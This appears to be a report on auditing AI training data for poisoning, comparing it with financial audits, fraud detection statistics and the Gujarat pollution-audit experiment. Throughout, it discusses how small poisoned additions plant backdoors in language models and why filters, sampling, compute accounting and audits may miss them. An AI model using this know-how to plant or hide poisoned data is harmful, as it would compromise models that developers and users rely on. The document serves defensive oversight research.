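| Method | Largest model tested (parameters) | Verifier sees the data | Could expose 250 undeclared documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | Yes | Probably not |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Yes, it is public | Yes, if someone replays the right steps |
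| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion, fine-tuning only | Yes | Yes, if the auditor replays the right steps |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | 3.5 million | No | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion, estimated from parts | No | No |

A more practical way to protect trade secrets may be to control where the check happens. Choi and colleagues suggest running it on computers that both sides trust, with no outside network connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes the same for countries that don't trust each other, with the verifier rerunning small parts of the training in a shared data centre. It rates the method's feasibility as medium and estimates that development will take one to five years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also recommends rerunning random samples, and adds that tests that need little compute should cover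 every stretch of training so that nobody can pass off pieces of different runs as one run.

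## Proposals to audit training data like company accounts

Replaying a training run can show which dataset a developer used, but someone still has to judge whether that dataset is sound and tell people who will never see it. Investors can't read a company's ledgers either, so an outside accountant examines the records and signs an opinion on them. Several groups of researchers have proposed similar audits for AI, some of which would cover training data. The comparison with company accounts works well for a developer's procedures and records, but much less well for finding poison, which the proposals hardly discuss.

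### How an audit of company accounts works

Suppose a chain of bakeries wants a bank loan, and its managers draw up accounts that show a profit of $10 million. An audit starts from claims like this one. The managers are responsible for the claims, and the auditor decides whether to believe them.

An auditor and the company being audited need to follow the same rules. Without them, a bakery that is paid in December for a wedding cake due in January could count the sale in either year. Accounting standards normally place the sale in January, so an auditor can call the December figure wrong rather than merely disagree with it.

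The auditor then decides how large an error would have to be to change a reader's decision. Accountants call this size materiality, and a common rule of thumb sets it at 5% of profit before tax, here $500,000. A smaller sum, such as a $20,000 bribe, can still be material because of what it reveals about the managers.

Next, the auditor tests the company's controls, which are its safeguards against error and theft. The bakery may have a rule that whoever orders flour cannot also approve the payment. The auditor picks a few dozen payments and checks whether different people placed the order and approved the payment. If employees followed the rule, the auditor can rely more on the company's records and examine fewer transactions.

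Auditors usually check the figures by examining the largest items one by one and a sample of the rest. They prefer evidence that the managers don't control, so they ask the bank to confirm the balance, write to customers about unpaid bills and count the stock.

Finally, the auditor signs an opinion. A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material errors, which means high confidence but not certainty. A lighter review gives only "limited assurance", which roughly means the accountant noticed nothing wrong. An auditor who finds serious errors, or can't get the records, must say so or decline to give an opinion.

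In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after an accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, explain that the board regularly reviews auditors' work and publishes its findings. If it criticises an audit firm's quality control, the firm has 12 months to fix the problem before the criticism becomes public. The board often finds that auditors gathered too little evidence.

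### What carries over to a dataset

| Company accounts | Closest counterpart for training data |
|---|---|
| Managers' claims about profits and debts | The developer's claims about sources, filtering and changes |
| Accounting standards | No agreed standard of a clean dataset |
| Controls, such as two people for each payment | Filters, access rights, signed logs of changes |
| A sample, plus every large item | A sample, but poison doesn't stand out by size |
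| Double entry, bank and customer records | Hashes, suppliers' records, replayed training |
| Materiality, often 5% of profit | No agreed threshold |
| Reasonable or limited assurance | Proposed levels of assurance for AI developers |
| A signed opinion | No standard form |
| The PCAOB | A proposed overseer of AI auditors |

The comparison is strongest on confidentiality. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), whose *Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed of the proposals, point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under strict terms. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" may study the other company's confidential records, but its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. AI developers could let auditors work on their premises under similar terms. Software can also help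 protect secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined's PySyft on specially secured processors that protect both sides' material, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Both kinds of audit also serve people who need to trust something they can't inspect. A hospital choosing an AI model, an insurer setting a premium and a government department awarding a contract would all like to know how the developer handled its data. Few such organizations could check for themselves, and no developer would want to give them all access, but they could all use the results of one good audit.

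The most useful idea to borrow from company audits is the test of controls. A developer could claim that every document came from a listed source and passed a particular version of a filter, and that anyone who changed the data afterwards signed a log. An auditor can test each part of that claim, but could not confirm that a corpus contains no poison. To guard against poisoning by insiders, the auditor could also check for separation of duties, meaning that no engineer can both add data and approve the addition.

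Brundage and colleagues warn that verifying a company's claims has little value if the company says only that it thought about safety before releasing a model. They therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own promises.

### Where the comparison fails

Nobody has agreed what those standards should be for training data. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) give the example of racist text, which a developer might want to remove even though a model may need some of it to recognise racism. Poison is even harder to define by content, because some of it, like Clarke and colleagues' number lists, looks harmless. A workable standard could specify the filters and records a developer must have, but not the features of a clean page.

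Datasets also have nothing like double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction twice. When the bakery buys $500 of flour, its books show $500 more flour and $500 less cash. If a clerk records only one side, the totals don't match. A dishonest manager can invent both sides, but may then need to fake an invoice, a supplier and a bank statement to support them. Adding a poisoned page to a corpus doesn't create a mismatch with any other page.

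The nearest substitute is compute accounting, in which an auditor compares the training a company has declared with the work its processors did. A large secret training run would show up as undeclared work. But the 250 documents of a gibberish backdoor would add only about 0.000004% to the work of training on 11 trillion tokens, far too little to notice.

Materiality fails for the same reason. No accountant would look for an error of about $4 in $100 million of profit, but poisoning the same tiny share of a dataset might be enough to plant a backdoor.

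Accountants already treat some small sums, such as bribes, as material, and dataset auditors could likewise treat any deliberate poisoning as material, whatever its size. That would be a sensible rule for handling poison once it is found, but it wouldn't make the poison easier to find. If errors affect 5% of a company's transactions, a random sample of about 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample would have to be enormous to have the same chance of including poison that makes up a tiny share of a corpus. Checking the biggest items first doesn't help either, since a poisoned page can be the same length as any other.

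Brundage and colleagues note that small, simple changes to an AI system, such as switching off a safety feature, can have big consequences, and that there is no consensus on which changes are material. They propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when something important changes. Conclusions about training data could lapse very often under this rule, because even adding clean examples can sometimes activate a dormant backdoor.

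### Who would examine the data, and what for

The three proposals differ in what they would show an auditor and why.

| Proposal | Who examines | What they examine | Attention to poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | An outside evaluator or a government auditor | Whole datasets, above a threshold | A reason to require filtering, not a stated aim of disclosure |
| Farley and Lansang | Certified auditors whom the company hires | Data, model and deployment | None |
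| Brundage and colleagues | Accredited private auditors | The whole company, in varying depth | One passing mention |

Hausenloy and colleagues would give the auditor the most data. Above a certain threshold, companies that develop models or sell data would have to submit the datasets used in pretraining and later training through a secure government platform. They would also have to give details of the sources, the filtering and any major changes.

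It isn't clear who would receive all this. The paper's introduction refers to a "third-party evaluator", but the detailed proposal refers to a government auditor. A government auditor could have legal powers to demand more information, whereas a private evaluator might have only a contract. Either would need a lot of expertise and computing power to analyse trillions of words usefully, and the researchers acknowledge that governments would have to build that expertise.

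The researchers want disclosure mainly to check that companies obtained their data legitimately and to show officials how fast AI training is growing. A separate proposal deals with poisoning by requiring developers to filter their data before training. Government safety agencies would set the criteria, and auditors would verify that the filters worked. This is a test of controls, which is a more realistic job for an auditor than reading the data. But the researchers don't say what share of poisoned data a filter should catch or how an auditor would measure that share.

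They also propose that companies selling data verify the identity of the developers who buy it, much as banks verify their customers. That might keep a dataset about biological weapons away from the wrong buyer, but it doesn't address poisoning, where the supplier is the suspect. To guard against that, the developer would need to check who produced the data.

Farley and Lansang want the government to require audits and certify the auditors. They divide an audit into three parts: the data, the model, and the way an organisation uses and updates the system. In the data, auditors would look for bias, invasions of privacy, openness to abuse and information irrelevant to the system's purpose. They would examine computer-generated training data just as closely.

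Their main example is an insurer whose AI system charges people in some neighbourhoods too much. Customers complain, and an auditor runs test applications and finds the same pattern. With access to the company's records, the auditor traces it to accident data from when more young drivers lived there. This is a good way to investigate a harm that people have noticed. But a backdoor may give nobody a reason to complain until an attacker uses the trigger, so nothing would prompt an investigation before then.

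The article is more useful on how to overcome trade secrecy. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, Farley and Lansang argue that the state grants companies the right to keep trade secrets and can limit it in the public interest. In 1937, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made fertiliser producers print a chemical analysis on every package. The comparison is imperfect, because a fertiliser label gives only a few percentages, while a training dataset may be among a developer's most valuable secrets. But only the auditor and the regulator would need to see the data, and Farley and Lansang also suggest confidentiality agreements and zero-knowledge proofs.

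Confidentiality agreements have their own dangers, as one of the article's examples shows. HireVue, which sells recruitment software, hired the auditing firm ORCAA to examine one of its products. The audit found that the product met a legal standard for non-discrimination, but ORCAA had not analysed any of the data behind the software's recommendations or the models most likely to be biased. Critics called the audit misleading, and a confidentiality agreement kept ORCAA from answering them. A developer could similarly advertise an audit of its training data when the auditor had checked only the paperwork.

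Farley and Lansang say a regulator might share details of one auditor's technology to improve the whole profession. This could backfire if applied to poisoning, because an attacker could use a published test to design poison that passes it. Sharing makes sense for bias audits, since nobody is trying to get a particular bias past the test.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose to audit whole companies, because an accurate, favourable report on one model can still mislead. The company may have a riskier model that it uses only internally, or may have changed the audited model since the audit. They suggest four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust a conclusion. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

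| Level | What the auditor sees of the training data | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | The company's statements about its training | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Parts of the data and samples of the training logs | $1 million or more | By mid-2026 |
| 3. High | The data, with cryptographic records of the training | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
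| 4. Very high | The data, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for every developer of leading models, and the second level soon for the few most advanced developers. They cite an early example of the first level, in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. When they wrote, they thought the third level looked very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They gave dates for both on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

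The levels differ most in how far the auditor relies on the company's honesty. At the first, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At the second, the auditor gathers direct evidence over several months but assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively cheating. At the third, auditors stay for years and can look into anything. The fourth borrows from arms control and should work even if the company uses every opportunity to deceive. It would include several independent teams and rewards for employees who report hidden computing.

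This order suits poisoning by insiders. If an executive secretly adds documents to a training run, a first-level auditor has almost no chance of finding out. Complete logs, surprise inspections and a reward for whistleblowers would make this much riskier for the executive. Even then, the auditor might have to exactly replay the relevant part of the training to detect an addition as small as 250 documents.

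This kind of audit is much less suited to poisoning by outsiders. If a stranger's poisoned pages have passed through the filters, the developer doesn't know about them and has nothing to hide. It could give the auditor every file, answer every question truthfully and pass at the highest level with the poison still in the corpus. More access would help the auditor search, but no level specifies how to search or how much poison the search should be able to find.

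Brundage and colleagues mention data poisoning only in a passage about hiring specialists, where they say the lead auditor should leave no gap between ordinary security risks, such as theft, and AI-specific ones, such as poisoning. They include the sabotage of advanced AI systems among the risks that audits should cover, so an auditor could reasonably extend the work to poisoned data. There is little experience to build on, because outside evaluators had rarely, if ever, seen a leading developer's training data.

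### Who would do the audits, and who would check them

Accounting firms are obvious candidates to audit training data. They know how to test approvals and logs, handle confidential records and write an opinion that outsiders can use. But accountants aren't trained to recognise a document that could plant a backdoor in a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large professional firm could lead an audit and remain responsible for all of it, while hiring specialists for the technical work. They also want strict separation between auditing and consulting, which would, for example, stop a firm from auditing a filter for poisoned data that it had designed for the developer.

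The risk of lawsuits might put some auditors off. An auditor is usually much smaller than the company it examines, and a single claim for damages could far exceed its fee. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need auditing. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but not so much that neither the auditor nor the developer is held responsible for a failure. Who pays the auditor is just as important, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over the result.

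Brundage and colleagues, like Farley and Lansang, want an overseer modelled on the PCAOB. Theirs would be a non-profit organisation whose standards need government approval. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and it might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Repeating an audit works for a bank balance because the bank can confirm the correct figure. But two dataset auditors who use similar tools could both miss the same backdoor, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. For poisoning, the overseer would learn more by planting test backdoors and checking whether auditors find them.

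Farley and Lansang hope that an overseer could also force auditors to improve their methods. They cite *Nuvio v. FCC*, in which a US court upheld a Federal Communications Commission order despite complaints that its deadline wasn't feasible. The order gave internet telephone companies 120 days to connect emergency calls to local services. By the same reasoning, a regulator could tell auditors to adopt techniques that are difficult or expensive.

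The precedent is weaker for poison detection than it looks, because the commission had evidence from tests that the companies could do what it asked. Nobody has comparable evidence for a reliable, general test for poisoned data. The Supreme Court has since told judges to decide for themselves how much power a law gives an agency, so the authors accept that Congress would have to give the overseer clear authority.

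### Disclosure that nobody checks

A cheaper alternative is to make developers describe their data publicly and let others judge it. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, and the EU requires a summary from developers of general-purpose models. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that too little ensures these disclosures are accurate, which they call an "enforcement gap". They find similar problems with food labels in the United States, and think AI disclosures are harder to check because the work is more technical.

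An outsider with access only to the finished model can verify very little of a summary of its training data. A model may have learned from a private document without ever repeating it, so the document's absence from the model's answers doesn't prove that it was left out of the training data. Outsiders also can't tell from those answers whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues think that checks of such claims may have to begin with complaints from workers, suppliers or customers who know that a claim is false.

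They also distinguish between checking whether a developer trained on the data it disclosed and checking whether it disclosed all the data it trained on. Only the second check, which is much harder, could expose a poisoned addition that the developer had hidden.

The summaries are also too general to help with poisoning. A developer can truthfully report that it used public web pages, and that description would cover both the poisoned pages and the clean ones. Shen and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between a policy's goal and the information it requires a "specification gap". An outsider needs some access to the data itself to look for poison.

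That access needn't always mean a full copy of the data. One option on their list is a membership query, in which an outsider submits a document and learns only whether it is in the dataset. This wouldn't reveal an unknown attack, but if researchers discovered a network of poisoned websites, they could ask every major developer whether its data included those pages. The developers would reveal almost nothing else about their data. Researchers would have to trust the developers' answers unless an auditor or a cryptographic proof verified them.

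### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning. Article 10 sets rules for the data used to train "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies must know where the data came from and how they prepared it, check it for bias, and make it as complete and free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attacks. Where appropriate, companies must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.

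Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

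Even then, an outsider will not routinely examine the data. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the Act lets a company assess its own system. Some biometric systems and regulated products need approval from a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. That body has a right to see the training data where its work requires it, and regulators have a similar right, but the Act doesn't specify a search for poisoned data that either must carry out.

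The two articles also don't directly govern the general-purpose models behind most chatbots. The quality rules in Article 10 are for high-risk systems, so Hausenloy and colleagues are too broad when they write that the Act already sets minimum quality requirements for pretraining datasets.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of leading AI models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

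A law can require an audit without requiring the auditor to examine training data, so much depends on the standard the auditor applies. Before Illinois passed its law, Brundage and colleagues observed that AI laws generally required companies to have safety policies but set few requirements for what the policies must contain. If an auditor in Illinois checks a developer against its own policy, the training data will matter only as far as the policy mentions it. The auditor could check, for example, whether a developer kept a promise to log every change to its data and test its filters each year. But a developer that promised nothing about its data could pass without the auditor examining any of it.

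## How often financial audits catch deliberate fraud

Data poisoning is more like fraud than error because the person responsible tries to hide it. A bookkeeper who records a January sale in December by mistake leaves the invoice in the file, but an embezzler may forge one, much as a poisoner may rewrite a page until it passes a filter. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, says that such concealment makes auditors more likely to miss a fraud than a mistake. Proposals for AI audits borrow heavily from financial auditing, so financial auditors' record of detecting concealed fraud is a useful guide to what AI audits could achieve.

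### Who notices first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys them about how frauds by employees, managers and owners were discovered. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| What first revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
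| Management review | 13% |
| Accident | 4% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Everything else | 23% |

About twice as many frauds were discovered by accident as by external auditors. 83% of the victims had an external auditor, but those auditors were the first to notice roughly one fraud in 40. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

Each investigator in the survey described only the largest case they had completed since January 2024, and had to be reasonably sure who was responsible, so the survey leaves out undetected fraud. Most respondents investigate fraud for their own employer and only 2% are external auditors, which may affect the kinds of case they see.

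The size of the frauds matters more. Most involved theft or misuse of an employer's assets, and the median loss was $104,000. Most of these thefts would fall below the materiality threshold in the bakery example, so an auditor could miss them without doing the job badly. Only 6% involved falsified accounts, the kind of fraud financial auditors mainly look for. A dataset auditor can't excuse missing poisoned data on the grounds that there was little of it, because even a tiny amount can do serious damage.

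Auditors do better with frauds at large companies, though somebody else usually exposes those too. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examines alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. An early version of the paper credits auditors with revealing 14% of them, compared with 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% for the media and 6% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

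### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

The same three economists later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to try to estimate how many frauds stay hidden (*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023). About a fifth of large US public companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Journalists were also looking for similar frauds, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

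The method compares the frauds that came to light among former Andersen clients, which faced extra scrutiny, with those at other companies. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, too early for the extra scrutiny to have deterred them. Suppose each group had 1,000 companies, and 30 frauds came to light among the former Andersen clients and 10 among the others. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny caught at most one third of it. The true share would be lower if some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden despite the extra scrutiny.

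Once the detection rate is known, the total follows from

share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ chance of being caught

If 3% of companies are eventually caught for a fraud under way in a given year, and the chance of being caught is one third, then about 9% were committing fraud.

The real data gave different detection rates for different kinds of misconduct.

| Measure of misconduct | Estimated share detected in normal times |
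|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors revealed | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud | 47% |
| Cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues rely mainly on the first two measures and put the overall detection rate at 33%, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. They estimate that 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. The word "fraud" is imprecise here, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

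The estimate depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research supports this assumption, having found little difference between Andersen's audits and those of its rivals. But suspicion of these clients could have led lawyers and new auditors to challenge borderline accounting that they would have accepted elsewhere, which would make ordinary detection look worse than it was. The figures also cover a period that ended in 2004, before the post-Enron reforms had much time to work.

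The first row of the table, which is the most useful for dataset audits, implies that auditors exposed fraud at former Andersen clients more than three times as often as at other companies. Auditors can evidently find much more when they are suspicious and have no earlier opinion to defend. A developer that kept the same dataset auditor for ten years would lose that advantage.

### What inspectors find in the auditors' files

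The most closely watched figure from the PCAOB's inspections is the share of audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for an opinion on the accounts or on the company's financial controls. The table combines results from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) with totals for the six largest firms from the PCAOB and from *Audit Insider* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own policy group.

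| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All six | 34% | 26% | 13% |

The Big Four's rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Smaller firms generally do worse. Across all firms the PCAOB inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

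These percentages are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of audits. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that inspectors choose most audits because they think the accounts are especially likely to contain a material error, and pick the rest at random. But inspectors examine only parts of each audit, so they can miss deficiencies in the rest.

A deficiency in an audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. An auditor may fail to check a bank balance that is correct. Of the 312 audits inspected in 2025, the Center for Audit Quality counted one in which the company had to correct its accounts. Deficiency figures measure whether auditors did the work, not whether the work would have caught a competent fraudster.

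The sharp improvement in 2025 is also open to doubt. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's disciplinary cases against auditors also fell, from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025.

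The post presents its explanation as speculative, since the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. Better audits, more lenient inspectors and choosing less risky audits to inspect would all lower the rate, and outsiders can't tell which of these is responsible. An overseer of AI auditors, which Brundage and colleagues want to model on the PCAOB, would have the same problem if it published pass rates without showing how thorough its inspections were.

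### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, claimed to have €1.9 billion that almost certainly never existed. This was about a quarter of its total assets, too much for any auditor to dismiss as immaterial. Wirecard said trustees held the money in Asian bank accounts, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines, and its auditor, EY, approved its accounts year after year.

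Auditors usually check a company's bank balance by asking the bank. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had not done this for the main Singapore accounts between 2016 and 2018, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. A direct request to the bank's head office would probably have revealed years earlier that the money was missing.

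The request would have had to reach the right people. After the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing the balances were false. They also linked junior employees to the false documents. An auditor who wrote to a contact supplied by Wirecard could therefore have received a convincing forgery.

A whistleblower and journalists were mainly responsible for exposing the fraud. Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, passed internal documents to the *Financial Times*, which published a series of articles starting in January 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Under pressure from further articles, Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit.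 KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the business. EY then pressed for proof of the cash, the Philippine banks disowned the documents meant to prove it, and EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

Outside auditors helped only after someone else had told them where to look. KPMG also had a narrower task than EY, because KPMG had to test specific allegations rather than the accounts as a whole.

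The equivalent shortcut for a dataset would be to accept the developer's own evidence of what it contains. An auditor might receive a spreadsheet of sources, a report that every document passed the filter, and a folder of sample pages the developer selected. All of these could look in order even if the developer trained the model on files from a different folder.

To avoid this, the auditor would draw the sample directly from the storage that the training run used, and replay parts of the run. The auditor could also ask outsiders to confirm the data, as financial auditors ask banks to confirm balances. A data supplier could send the auditor its own hash of the files it delivered. Common Crawl's archives are public, so the auditor could fetch the original pages and check that they contain the documents the developer attributes to Common Crawl. Software could do this for the entire corpus,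 which would expose a document that an employee had invented and labelled as an ordinary web page.

This check works against insiders because they have to lie about where the poisoned data came from. It would miss poisoned data that a stranger had posted on a real website, because Common Crawl would correctly confirm that the page was genuine.

### What audits prevent

Auditors object to being judged by how many frauds they catch. In *Fighting Fraud*, McGowan and McNeal (2024) respond to the previous ACFE survey, in which external auditors found 3% of the cases. McGowan works for the Center for Audit Quality and McNeal for the ACFE. They argue that external auditors are often the last line of defence, because they arrive after the company's own staff have had months to notice a problem. On this view, a much higher figure would mean that companies were failing to catch fraud early.

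This argument has some merit, but it could be used to excuse almost any result, since we would also expect a low figure if auditors were bad at finding fraud. Their other evidence is more helpful. In the same survey, victims with external audits had losses 52% smaller than those without, and discovered the frauds twice as fast. But audited organisations may differ in other ways, such as having more money to spend on controls, so the audits may not have caused all of that difference.

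Audits can reduce fraud without detecting any. A manager who expects the auditor to write to the bank may decide not to invent a bank balance. Regular audits also force a company to keep invoices, reconcile its accounts and record who approved what, which makes theft harder and later investigations easier. When an auditor persuades a company to correct an error before publishing its accounts, the correction never appears in statistics on fraud.

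*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) provides better evidence from foreign companies listed on US stock exchanges. US law subjects their auditors to PCAOB inspection, but some governments refused to let the inspectors in. The paper compares auditors who could expect an inspection with those who couldn't, including how each group's work changed after inspections became possible.

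Auditors within the PCAOB's reach issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Countries that admitted the inspectors may have differed from the others in ways that the study couldn't fully remove, and none of the three measures counts proven frauds. But the results fit the claim that auditors work harder when somebody may check their files. (An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar idea with factory pollution.)

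Dyck and colleagues calculate that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the reform that created the PCAOB, would pay for itself if it cut the share of companies that start a fraud by one percentage point, or about a tenth. They estimate that corporate fraud cost US shareholders $254 billion in 2004, while complying with the act cost companies about $19.9 billion a year. An early version of their whistleblower study found that people whose job was to detect fraud uncovered 35% of cases before the act and slightly more than half afterwards.

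A dataset audit could bring some of the same benefits as a financial audit. Developers would probably keep better records if they expected an outsider to ask for them, and would find more duplicates, mislabelled files and missing licences as a result. An employee who wanted to add poisoned documents would have to forge a source, get a colleague to approve them and avoid being reported. Tips are the most common way frauds are discovered, so a protected channel for engineers to report suspicious changes might catch more than another round of sampling. Only 14% of the victims in the ACFE survey offered rewards to whistleblowers.

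Deterrence depends on the attacker having something to lose. An executive or a contractor could lose a job or go to prison, but an anonymous stranger who posts poisoned text on the web risks very little, even if an auditor later finds the text. The stranger also has no colleagues at the developer, so there may be nobody there to send a tip.

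## Two tests of mandatory third-party audits: Indian factories and New York hiring software

In finance, the company under audit usually chooses and pays its auditor. Two cases outside finance show how much that can matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers stopped some factories from choosing their auditors and measured the effects on the audits and on pollution. New York City requires employers to have their hiring software audited for bias, but lets them choose the auditor and largely decide whether the law applies to them.

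### Factories that hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the pollution audits in 1996, after farmers sued the state for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to get an audit every year, usually from a private firm they hired themselves. The auditors visited once in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

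The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports, and a factory that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Some audits sold for as little as $200, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed in private that the reports were unreliable.

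Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how unreliable the auditors were by sending independent engineers to repeat their readings. The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

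Someone inventing a figure would naturally choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously good. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Nobody would bribe an auditor to make a clean factory look dirtier, so some auditors had probably written down a passing number without measuring anything.

### Taking the choice away

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

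1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

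The table compares the auditors' readings with the engineers' for all pollutants. The percentages are approximate because they come from the study's statistical estimates.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Just under the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
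| Just under the limit, according to engineers | 10% | 9% |

Under the old system, auditors passed 29 percentage points more readings than the engineers did. The new system cut that gap to about five points. False reporting continued, especially for chimney dust, where auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading at a factory the researchers had assigned to them than at one that had hired them. This suggests that the main problem was the terms of the work, not a shortage of competent auditors.

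The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the measured reduction depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in wastewater, with no clear change in air pollution.

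The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe action for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

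### Which parts of the package worked

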